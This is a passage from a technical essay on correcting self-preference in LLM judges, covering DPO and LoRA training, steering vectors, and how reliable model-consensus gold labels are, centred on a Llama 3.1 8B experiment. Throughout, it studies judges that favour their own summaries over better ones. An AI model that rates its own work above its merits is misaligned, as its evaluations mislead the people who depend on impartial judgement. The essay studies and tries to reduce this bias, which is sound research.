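| 99.99% sure | 9.21 | 0.335 | 0.28 |
| Long texts, rejected one favoured by 50 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Changing a verdict takes only a modest drop in the loss. If a judge was 99% sure of the wrong answer, its verdict flips before the loss on that pair has fallen by a third, while the pair still has more than three quarters of its original weight in the gradient.

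Preferences between long texts are much harder to flip because a text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the chosen text is 25 tokens longer and each extra token lowers the log-probability by 2 units, it starts 50 units behind, however good it is. By the time such a pair is about to flip, its gradient has almost vanished. Verdicts avoid this problem because each is a single token.

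Chen, Malladi and colleagues saw this difficulty in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. For Pythia, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped when held-out loss was lowest. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. The hardest pairs to learn were also substantially longer. These results are a poor guide to how often a one-token verdict will flip.

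The warning about the loss does carry over. Suppose a judge favours the gold verdict at 60% and training raises this to 95%. Its log-odds rise by 2.54 and its loss falls to 0.574, but its verdict stays the same. A judge that starts out favouring the wrong verdict at 90% switches to the gold verdict at a higher loss, 0.589. The experimenter therefore has to count the corrected verdicts, because a falling average loss can't show how many there are.

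In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the fading push "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1, the reference model is wrong by 3 units of log-odds, and training has reduced the error to 1. The ranking is still wrong, but the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12. They propose treating the reference model as neutral on any pair it gets wrong, so that the push depends on the remaining error. This gave an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on text-writing benchmarks.

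That remedy would help a one-token judge less. With the same errors and a beta of 0.1, the weight under plain DPO is still 0.45. The proposed change would raise the starting weight from 0.50 to 0.55 when the judge gives the wrong verdict 90% probability, and to 0.61 when it gives it 99%. The effect could be greater at a larger beta.

### Verdicts that flip in one order only

DPO starts by weighting every pair equally, so the verdicts closest to even tend to flip first. If a judge has a position bias, this can make a verdict that was consistently wrong depend on which summary comes first. In the bridge example, the judge favours its vague summary in both orders, but the log-odds of the gold verdict are −1.39 in one order and −0.41 in the other. If training raises both by 1.0, the judge gives the vague summary a probability of 0.60 in the first order and 0.36 in the second.

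The outcome for this pair depends on the scoring rule. The vague summary's average score across the two orders is 0.48, so averaging gives the factual summary a narrow win. If a win must hold in both orders, the pair is a tie. If the experimenter discards inconsistent pairs, this one drops out of the results, and the judge's rate of illegitimate self-preference falls even though the judge gives the gold verdict in only one of the two orders.

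### What a split panel should teach

Theorem 4.1 concerns the point at which a verdict flips. Another result from Chen, Malladi and colleagues, Theorem 3.1, gives the point at which training ought to stop. Let v be the true share of raters who prefer the chosen output. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the optimisation is perfect, then

odds after training = odds before training × ( v / (1 − v) )^(1/β)

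The odds are the probability of the chosen output divided by that of the rejected one. Suppose a gold panel of three splits 2–1, and take its vote as the true share, so v is 2/3. Then v / (1 − v) is 2, and with a beta of 0.1 the multiplier is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. The table shows the probability that a perfectly trained judge would give the gold verdict after a 2–1 vote.

| Beta | Multiplier | Judge was 80% sure of the wrong verdict | 90% sure | 99% sure |
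|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 88.9% | 78.0% | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 50.0% | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

With a small beta, even a one-vote majority overturns nearly any verdict, and the judge ends up assigning more than 90% probability to a verdict that only two thirds of the panel supported. With a large beta, the judge keeps its original verdict. At a beta of 0.5, the bridge judge would assign equal probability to both verdicts.

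Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, express the same limit as a condition on the reference model. The ideal model prefers the chosen output only if

L_ref > −(reward of chosen − reward of rejected) / β

For a 2–1 vote, the difference in reward is log 2, or 0.69. At a beta of 0.1, the condition fails only if the judge was more than 99.9% sure of the wrong verdict. At a beta of 0.5, the threshold is 80%. They conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the condition fails. This seems to conflict with Theorem 3.1, which gives both methods the same optimum for any reference model. But they are right that a perfectly trained model can still prefer the rejected output, even though its loss fell during training.

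All this assumes that the training data record how the panel split. Gold consensus labels don't, so a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce identical preference pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against reading a single recorded preference as a unanimous one, because if v were 1 the ideal odds would be infinite. The loss on a consensus label keeps falling as the log-odds rise, so it has no minimum at 91%, 99% or any other probability below 100%.

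With consensus labels, beta controls only how quickly each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks, and no longer sets where the judge should end up. At a beta of 0.1, a pair's weight halves once its log-odds have risen by 11, which multiplies the odds by about 59,000. Most training runs will have ended long before that for other reasons, such as a fixed number of steps. The learning rate and the length of training therefore probably do more than beta to determine how far a judge moves. Including one preference pair per panel member could keep the information in a split vote, because the dissenting vote would move the judge toward the other verdict.

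Real models also fall well short of what the formula predicts. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested four open models trained with DPO or RLHF on comparisons from AlpacaFarm. The models gave the preferred text the higher probability in 40% to 54% of cases, while the formula predicted 73% to 99% at the median of the beta values they tried. Length accounts for some of the difficulty, as with flipping, so a judge with one-token verdicts would probably come closer to the prediction.

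### The low-rank adapter

Training a large model in full is expensive because the optimiser has to store extra numbers for every weight it changes. With the low-rank adapter that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), only the small addition needs them. For a frozen weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as some matrices in Llama 3.1 8B do, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 64, A has 64 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 64 columns. Together they hold 524,288 numbers, or 3.1% of the original. A condenses W₀'s 4,096 inputs into 64 numbers, and B turns those into adjustments to W₀'s 4,096 outputs. The constant α scales the adjustments.

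An adapter's rank limits how many different patterns in the input it can respond to at each matrix, but not how strongly it responds, so even an adapter of very low rank can reverse a verdict. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. LoRA also cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

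A low-rank adapter suits DPO in two ways. First, A starts with random values but B starts at zero, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins identical to the reference model. The loss therefore starts at 0.693. Second, DPO needs L_ref for every pair, and because the original weights never change, the experimenter can recover the reference model by switching the adapter off. Without an adapter, the experimenter would have to keep a second copy of the model in memory or compute the L_ref values beforehand. Computing them beforehand is also easy for one-token verdicts, since each prompt needs only one stored number.

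A developer can also turn the adapter on when the model judges and off when it writes, so that training it as a judge doesn't change the answers it writes.

Beta affects how hard the loss pushes on the verdicts in the training pairs, while the LoRA rank limits the form of the weight changes. Neither directly controls how the judge responds to other prompts.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

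If an adapter learned much less than full fine-tuning, a failed correction might only mean that the adapter was too small. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared the two directly under DPO in *BA-DPO*, a study of how models absorb their raters' biases. They built a set of answers that end in a signature, and simulated raters who on average favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the ratings for 1,000 steps with a beta of 0.1, either in full or with a rank-32 adapter, and measured the probability that the model would sign with each kind of name.

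| Training | Learning rate | Woman's name | Black-coded name | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.498 | 0.517 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.964 | 0.992 | 0.037 |
| LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.952 | 0.988 | 0.038 |
| LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.032 |

Full fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a woman's name by about 3.3. The adapter raised them by about 3.0 at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but overshot at forty times, raising them by about 5.5. *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, also recommends about ten times the usual rate, and warns that people often forget to raise it when they switch to LoRA.

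The faster adapter moved the choice of name much further, yet its average divergence from the reference model (last column of the table) was slightly lower. Divergence averaged over whole answers is therefore a poor measure of how much one decisive token has changed.

The comparison used a single random seed and a very small model. Choosing a name is more like giving a verdict than writing an essay is, but it was also easy to learn because most of the raters had similar preferences. A judge has to compare two summaries, which could be harder for an adapter to learn.

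There is some evidence that an adapter's low rank doesn't limit this kind of training. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, which the company had expected because reinforcement learning conveys so little information. The argument should extend to DPO on verdicts, where each label carries at most one bit. The adapter's placement does matter, since adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even when a higher rank gave them as many trainable parameters.

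Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested outputs more like a judge's, though they trained with cross-entropy instead of DPO. They trained two models, each with 400 million weights, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which classifies text, and the other was a decoder, which generates text and in some runs gave its label as a single verdict token. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA. For the encoder, the gap closed when they tuned the learning rates for both methods with the same search. They did not run that search for the decoder, so LoRA may still be slightly worse for generated verdicts.

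The training data made a larger difference. When the LoRA model had to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its accuracy rose by 4.0 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it cannot inform the verdict when the model is in use. It can only have changed what the model learned in training, presumably by tying the label to the content of the prompt, which is absent from a preference pair of "2" and "1".

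The trained models also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. On prompts like those in training, all of them beat an 8B instruction-following model that had not received this training. But they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3%. This happened with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

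## The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove self-preference without training, by adjusting a judge's internal state while it runs. They trained a judge with DPO on gold consensus labels mainly for comparison, so the DPO result takes up one row of one table. It is still the most direct evidence on whether DPO corrects self-preference.

### The summaries and the panel

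The judge was Llama 3.1 8B and the rival was GPT-3.5, which summarises about as well. Each model summarised 1,000 XSUM articles in one sentence of at most 30 words. The gold panel consisted of Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Barzdukas and colleagues discarded items where the order of the summaries changed the judge's or the panel's verdict, but do not say how many of the 1,000 were left.

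Some of the choices were close. One article reports that Edinburgh's trams have started running and that Scotland's first minister has set up an inquiry into their cost. Llama's summary leads with the inquiry but dates the project to 2003, a year the article doesn't give. GPT-3.5's summary leads with the trams and then mentions the inquiry. Llama chose its own summary and the panel chose GPT-3.5's, so the item counts as illegitimate self-preference.

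With authorship hidden, Llama gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.52, according to a chart from Barzdukas and colleagues. The panel preferred Llama's summaries 48% of the time, so the bias was only about 4 points. This fits the result of Yang, Hu and colleagues, who found no self-preference in the same model. When the prompt identified Llama's summary, the average rose to 0.72.

The second prompt encourages that result, though, by telling the judge to "consider your own writing preferences when making this decision" and to answer "Mine" or "Other". It also misstates the writers' task as producing three or four lines of highlights.

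An earlier blog post from the same team, *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs* by Nguyen, Barzdukas, Bozoukov and Fu, gave a much higher figure. Llama preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's in 77.5% of comparisons. The summaries were longer, at about 100 words, and the team kept only verdicts that were confident and the same whichever summary came first. They had no gold panel yet and inferred that the preference was excessive from Llama's slightly lower score on MMLU, but a test of factual knowledge is a poor guide to which model writes better summaries.

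### The training recipe

Each preference pair used the prompt that hides authorship, with the panel's verdict as the chosen output. Barzdukas and colleagues included all three kinds of item that they distinguish, so the data contained verdicts to keep as well as verdicts to change. They give these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Adapter rank | 64 |
| Adapter α | 64 (so α / r = 1) |
| Beta | 0.1 |
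| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate schedule | linear, with warm-up over the first tenth of training |
| Passes over the data | 3 |
| Batch size | 8 pairs |
| Optimiser | 8-bit AdamW, no weight decay |
| Random seed | 42 |

The training run is short. If every article supplied one pair, three passes in batches of eight would take 375 updates. Discarded items would lower that number, and using both orders of each pair would double it. The learning rate averages about half its peak because it rises from zero and then falls back.

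Ferrara and colleagues' adapter took 1,000 steps at the same stated learning rate to raise the log-odds of a woman's name by about 3.0, which was an easier change to learn. If Llama starts out giving the wrong verdict 99% probability, the log-odds must shift by 4.60 to reach even odds, so training may have been too short to flip many of its biased verdicts.

Barzdukas and colleagues report only this configuration of DPO, which they describe as a realistic baseline for ordinary users. They tried their own method at several layers of the model and several strengths. DPO might have done better with similar tuning, or it might have overturned more of the correct verdicts too.

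### The flip rates

The main results are flip rates for each of the three kinds of verdict. A perfect correction would flip every verdict of the first kind and none of the other two kinds.

| Intervention | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |
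| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |

DPO moved about half of the biased verdicts to the panel's choice and overturned about a tenth of the verdicts that already agreed with the panel. The effect is clearly selective, since random verdicts would have flipped about 50% of the cases in every group. The judge also doesn't seem to have learned simply to reject its own summaries, because it would then have flipped far more than 11% of the verdicts where it chose its own summary and the panel agreed.

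### Steering vectors

The last four rows of the table are for steering vectors. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the experimenter adds to the activations at one layer while the model runs. A multiplier sets the vector's strength, and the model's weights don't change.

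Barzdukas and colleagues made their vectors in two ways. For the averaged vector, they used a method they call contrastive activation addition. They recorded the activations on prompts that led to unbiased verdicts and on prompts that led to biased ones, averaged each set, and took the difference. For the optimised vector, they used gradient descent to find the addition that made the desired verdicts most probable. They ran 20 steps on the fifth of the biased items on which Llama had been most confident in its own summary.

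Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the biased verdicts, nearly twice as many as DPO did. But they also flipped 47% to 93% of the verdicts in which Llama had correctly chosen its own summary. The averaged vectors mostly did not change Llama's verdicts for GPT-3.5, so their main effect was to make the judge pick GPT-3.5's summary almost every time.

The average probability does not show this damage. Barzdukas and colleagues report that the optimised vector lowered Llama's average for its own summaries from 0.72 to 0.54 with authorship shown, and from 0.52 to 0.50 with authorship hidden. Both results are close to the panel's 0.48, yet with authorship hidden the vector overturned about half of the verdicts that had been right.

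Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that the vectors are unstable because legitimate and illegitimate self-preference lie along different directions in the model's activations, or have no simple direction at all. They may be right, but the training data offer a simpler explanation for the optimised vector. It was trained only on verdicts that needed to change, so nothing in its training penalised changing the others. Most of DPO's pairs probably came from verdicts that should be kept. A fair comparison would train both methods on the same examples.

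A vector is also less precise than an adapter, because it adds the same numbers whatever the prompt contains, while an adapter's adjustment depends on its input. In the team's earlier blog post, the best vector flipped about 85% of the verdicts where Llama had preferred GPT-3.5's summary, but only about 26% of those where Llama had preferred its own.

Another remedy is to disguise the answers instead of changing the judge. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But self-preference came back when the rewriting removed more of the difference in style.

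### Which numbers are flip rates?

The row for the warning in the prompt is very hard to believe as printed. The warning told Llama that judges tend to favour their own outputs, but that it should still choose its own if that was objectively better. If the figures are flip rates, Llama kept every biased verdict but reversed its correct verdicts in every case where its own summary was better and in 88% of the cases where GPT-3.5's was better.

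The row makes sense if the last two figures are the share of verdicts that stayed the same. In that case, the warning corrected nothing, left 88% of the unbiased agreement in place and changed no legitimate verdict, which is roughly what one would expect if the judge mostly ignored it. Barzdukas and colleagues give this reading some support by defining stability in the text as the share of correct votes that the judge preserves, although they describe all the entries as flip rates in the table's caption.

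The figures for the optimised vector with authorship shown have the same problem. As printed, the vector turned Llama away from its own summary in 78% of the legitimate cases but only 23% of the illegitimate ones. If the 78%, and the 83% printed for unbiased agreement, are instead the shares of verdicts Llama kept, the vector flipped 22% of the legitimate cases, 23% of the illegitimate ones and 17% of the unbiased agreement, which would be an ordinary weak effect.

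But the table can't report verdicts kept throughout. If it did, DPO would have preserved only 8% and 11% of the correct verdicts, even though its training rewarded exactly those verdicts. The figures for the averaged vectors would also make no sense, and the paper discusses them as flip rates. Most likely, the table mixes two measures and the DPO row does contain flip rates. This explanation is inferred from which numbers are plausible, though, and a correction from the team would be more reliable.

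### When the training pays off

Flip rates alone do not show whether DPO made Llama a better judge, because 49% of a small group can be fewer verdicts than 10% of a large one. Let b be the share of items that are illegitimate self-preference, and e the flip rate among all the correct verdicts. Then

change in agreement with the panel = 0.49 × b − e × (1 − b)

This is zero when

b = e / (0.49 + e)

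The value of e depends on the mix of correct verdicts. If they are all unbiased agreement, e is 0.08 and the break-even share is 14%; if they are all legitimate self-preference, the figures are 0.11 and 18%. DPO therefore raises agreement with the gold labels only if biased items make up more than roughly 14 to 18% of the set, depending on the mix.

Barzdukas and colleagues don't give the sizes of the groups, but the agreement rates in their human check of the gold labels are only possible if about 11 to 22% of the checked items were biased. That range includes the break-even point. The range can be narrowed a little because Llama and the panel each favoured Llama's summaries about half the time. This implies that the two groups of correct verdicts were about equal in size, which puts the biased share near 17% and the break-even share near 16%.

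On those figures, 1,000 items would contain about 170 biased verdicts and 415 correct verdicts of each kind. DPO would correct 83 of the biased verdicts and make 79 of the correct ones wrong. The net gain of four is well within chance variation in the flips, which could shift the result by about 20 either way even if all 1,000 articles had passed the order test.

So DPO probably left Llama agreeing with the panel about as often as before, but on different items. The calculation covers only the three groups in the paper, so it leaves out any verdicts in which Llama had wrongly rejected its own summary.

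The vectors perform much worse. With authorship hidden, the optimised vector corrects as many verdicts as it spoils only when about a third of the items are biased. On the same hypothetical set of 1,000 items, it would correct 165 verdicts and spoil about 400.

DPO looks more useful for a more biased judge. If 30% of the items were illegitimate self-preference and the flip rates stayed the same, agreement with the panel would rise by about 8 points. A developer could also train on a larger share of biased items, but that would probably change the flip rates. With fewer correct verdicts in the training data, the judge might change more of its correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

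### Training items, seeds and replication

All of this assumes that the flip rates would hold on new articles. Barzdukas and colleagues write that they trained on "all examples" of the three kinds of verdict, and they report flip rates for the same three kinds. They don't describe setting any articles aside for testing, so they probably tested the judge on the pairs they had trained it on.

If so, the 49% would mean that Llama still gave the wrong verdict on about half of the biased pairs after three passes through the right answers, which again suggests that the training was too short. It would be weak evidence of how the judge handles unfamiliar articles, where there would probably be fewer corrections and perhaps more damage. If the team did hold some articles back, 49% is a more impressive result. Barzdukas and colleagues released their code, which is the obvious place to check whether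 they did.

The team also do not say whether a flipped verdict had to hold in both orders. This matters because verdicts close to even can flip in only one order, and the team concede that order effects still interfered with their results for the averaged vectors after they discarded the affected items. They suggest having judges score summaries one at a time in future work.

The DPO result comes from a single training run. A different random seed would change the adapter's starting values and the order of the training pairs, which could flip verdicts that were nearly even. Three or four more runs would have taken little compute for a model of this size. Without them, readers can't tell whether 49% is typical of the recipe or whether 35% or 60% would have been just as likely.

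There is no known replication of the DPO experiment, on the same model or newer ones. Roytburg and colleagues reran earlier designs with their baseline, but not this one. The original paper briefly covers a second task, programming problems from the APPS collection, where Llama rated its own answers far above the impartial score. It reports no DPO result for that task.

Every model in the experiment dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges could respond quite differently. In those that mark their own answers down, as many did in the tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues, illegitimate self-preference may be too rare for this training to reach its break-even point.

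## How far a consensus of models can serve as the right answer

In the results for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, a verdict counts as corrected when it changes to match the gold panel's choice. These changes make Llama a better judge only if the panel was right, particularly on the items where it and Llama disagreed.

### Condorcet's argument

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 how often a jury reaches the right decision by voting. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

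P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding more such judges brings the majority's accuracy as close to 100% as one likes.

For a majority vote to improve on individual judges, the judges have to be better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. They also have to err independently, since three copies of one model are no better than one. And they have to be roughly equal in skill for the majority to beat every member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the first judge alone.

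Even when all this holds, a narrow vote is weak evidence. When judges are equally accurate, opposing votes cancel, so a 2–1 decision is only as reliable as one judge's opinion. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a 2–1 decision is also right 80% of the time and a 3–0 decision 98.5% of the time, but both produce the same gold consensus label.

Barzdukas and colleagues took the idea of a gold panel from Chen, Wang and colleagues, who make a similar argument about bias. In their model, each panel member has its own bias, as the judge does. If these biases are small or scatter around zero, the panel's average is close to the truth, but if most of them point the same way, averaging doesn't remove the part they share.

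### What people thought of the panel's verdicts

Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of the panel's decisions on the news summaries.

| Items | People agreed with the panel |
|---|---|
| All | 80.2% |
| Legitimate self-preference | 84.7% |
| Unbiased agreement | 90.5% |
| Illegitimate self-preference | 43.8% |

On the items where Llama was supposedly biased, people agreed with the panel 44% of the time. If they had to choose one of the two summaries, they chose Llama's in the other 56% of cases. The paper doesn't say whether they could call a tie, or how many people took part. If some of the disagreements were ties, people chose Llama's summary less than 56% of the time, and if more than about one item in eight was a tie, they chose the panel's preferred summary more often than Llama's.

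Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the panel struggles with ambiguous cases, which matter most for self-preference, but they regard its labels as a reasonable proxy for human preference. The overall agreement of 80% supports that view, but it is the wrong figure for judging a correction, because Llama already agreed with the panel on most of those items.

A low figure on the disputed items is less surprising than it looks. Suppose the panel is right with probability p and the judge with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

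P(panel right, given that they disagree) = p(1 − q) / ( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) )

When a panel of models and a judge disagree about which of two answers is better, the panel is right only half the time if the two are equally accurate, however accurate they are. If the panel is right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, and their errors are independent, the panel is right in 69% of disagreements, so nearly a third of the labels meant to correct the judge are wrong. A panel therefore has to be clearly more accurate than the judge it is correcting.

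By this measure, there is no evidence that Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together chose summaries better than an 8B model did. This is odd, because some of those models are much stronger. One explanation is that the human opinions were noisy too. Two competent one-sentence summaries of the same article often differ very little, and if people were close to guessing, they would agree with any panel about half of the time. In that case, many of the disputed items have no right answer, and using them would train Llama to reproduce the panel's preferences.

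### What the percentages imply

The earlier estimate that about 11 to 22% of the items were biased comes from these agreement rates. The numbers from here to the end of the human check are calculated from the published figures; Barzdukas and colleagues do not report them.

Let b be the share of biased items among the 283, and c the average agreement with people in the other two groups combined. The overall figure is a weighted average, so

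0.438 × b + c × (1 − b) = 0.802

b = (c − 0.802) / (c − 0.438)

Since c must lie between 0.847 and 0.905, b lies between 11% and 22%, which is 31 to 62 items. If the other two groups are equal in size, c is 0.876 and b is 17%, or about 48 items. All this assumes that the 283 include no cases where Llama wrongly rejected its own summary.

So few items make the main DPO result imprecise. If the 49% flip rate comes from 48 items, its 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the true rate could be from 35% to 63%. With 31 items the margin is 18 points, and with 62 it is 12. Differences between training runs would add to this uncertainty. The human figure of 43.8% is about as uncertain. It is compatible with people being evenly split between Llama and the panel, but not with the 85% to 90% agreement in the other groups.

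Barzdukas and colleagues write that people checked "every annotated decision". If so, only 283 of the 1,000 articles may have remained after the researchers discarded the verdicts that depended on presentation order. DPO would then have trained on only 283 items, and three passes in batches of eight would take about 106 updates, or twice that if both orders went into the training data. With so few updates, it would be more likely that the training was too short.

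### Would people agree more with the trained judge?

Before training, Llama agreed with people on 56.2% of the biased items, assuming no ties. DPO then flipped 49% of its verdicts. If the flips were unrelated to what people preferred, agreement on those items afterwards would be

0.51 × 56.2% + 0.49 × 43.8% = 50.1%

Flipping every biased verdict would lower agreement with people's verdicts to 43.8%, and the steering vectors that flipped 97% of them would lower it to about 44%. So on these items, the better a method did by the panel's standard, the less it would agree with people.

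The flips may have been related to human opinion. If DPO changed mainly the verdicts that people also thought wrong, agreement could have risen as high as 95%. If it changed mainly the verdicts that people thought right, agreement could have fallen to 7%. Comparing the human choices with Llama's verdicts after training, item by item, would show how agreement changed. This would need no new annotation if the 283 checked items include the ones used for the flip rates.

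The same calculation for all the items, with 17% biased and the rest split equally between the other two groups, gives Llama about 82% agreement with people before training, slightly more than the panel's. If the flips in all three groups were unrelated to human opinion, Llama's agreement would fall to about 75%. The actual fall was probably smaller, and there may have been none, because DPO tends to flip verdicts that were already close to even, and people may well have disagreed with many of those verdicts. The break-even share of 14 to 18% calculated earlier doesn't show whether agreement with people fell, because it concerns only agreement with the panel.

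### Nine judges with two effective votes

Condorcet's other condition, independence, is easier to test on tasks with many human labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 sentence pairs to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

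For each judge, Kohli made a list with a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer, and then measured how strongly the lists correlated. The average correlation between two judges, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, converts this into a number of effective votes for k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

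A panel of k uncorrelated judges has k effective votes, and a panel of perfectly correlated judges has one. The nine models have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli also ran the panel on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on questions about which of two explanations is more likely (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

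| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (first set of sentence pairs) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best judge did about as well as the majority or better on every task. Panels are still useful because a developer without correct answers can't tell which judge is best, and panels tend to beat the average judge. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike, and the effective number of votes on MNLI fell to 1.94.

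Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. About 70% of the items that all nine models got wrong were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

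### Three judges

For a gold panel of three, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 effective votes. Across all trios of the nine models, Kohli measured an average of 1.69, and the best trio reached 1.95. RewardBench, which is closer to the task of choosing between summaries, has a higher correlation (0.44), so three judges have about 1.6 effective votes there.

The number of effective votes doesn't translate directly into accuracy, but a toy model illustrates the loss. Suppose three judges, each right 80% of the time, give identical verdicts on 39% of items, as if they had copied one another, and vote independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39. The majority is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% if the judges always voted independently, and a unanimous vote is right 88% of the time, compared with 98.5%. The panel is still more accurate than one judge,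 but its unanimous votes are much less reliable than they seem.

Barzdukas and colleagues took their three panel members from different developers, which prevents a model from voting for a summary written by itself or a closely related model. Using different developers probably does little to make the votes independent, though. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was only about 0.05 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The difference between same-family and different-family pairs was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11.

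Stronger panel members would not necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. They would still be right more often, but voting would remove fewer of the remaining mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When judges compare two summaries, there is only one wrong option, so judges that err on the same item always vote for the same wrong answer.

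Adding more judges to the panel helps very little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes from 32 judges. Changing which judges were on the panel helped more. In panels of five or seven, they replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different errors. A measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and its accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A developer would need some human labels to find such a combination.

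Llama's errors are probably correlated with the panel's as well. Where the two make the same mistake, Llama's verdict counts as correct and DPO reinforces the mistake. Votes alone can't reveal a bias that all the labellers share. On the estimate of 48 biased items, people rejected about 56 of the panel's 283 verdicts, and Llama had agreed with the panel on roughly half of those.

### When the judges have something to check against

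Models are more likely to share errors on some kinds of question than on others. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models factual claims with a number or a name changed. Without a source to consult, all three models accepted the same claim with a wrong number 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For claims with a wrong name, they did so 18 times as often. When the models had a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim.

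A panel that compares news summaries can check them against the article, so it should be fairly reliable at spotting a wrong date or an invented detail. The article helps less when both summaries are accurate but differ in emphasis. If the disputed items were mainly matters of emphasis, that may be why people mostly agreed with the panel overall but not on those items. Sorting the disputed items by whether either summary contains a factual error would test this.

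### Consensus as a target for correction

The best evidence in favour of consensus comes from *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that corrects judges without human labels. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. A small neural network then adjusted how far each verdict moved the ratings, partly according to how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average across all ten judges.

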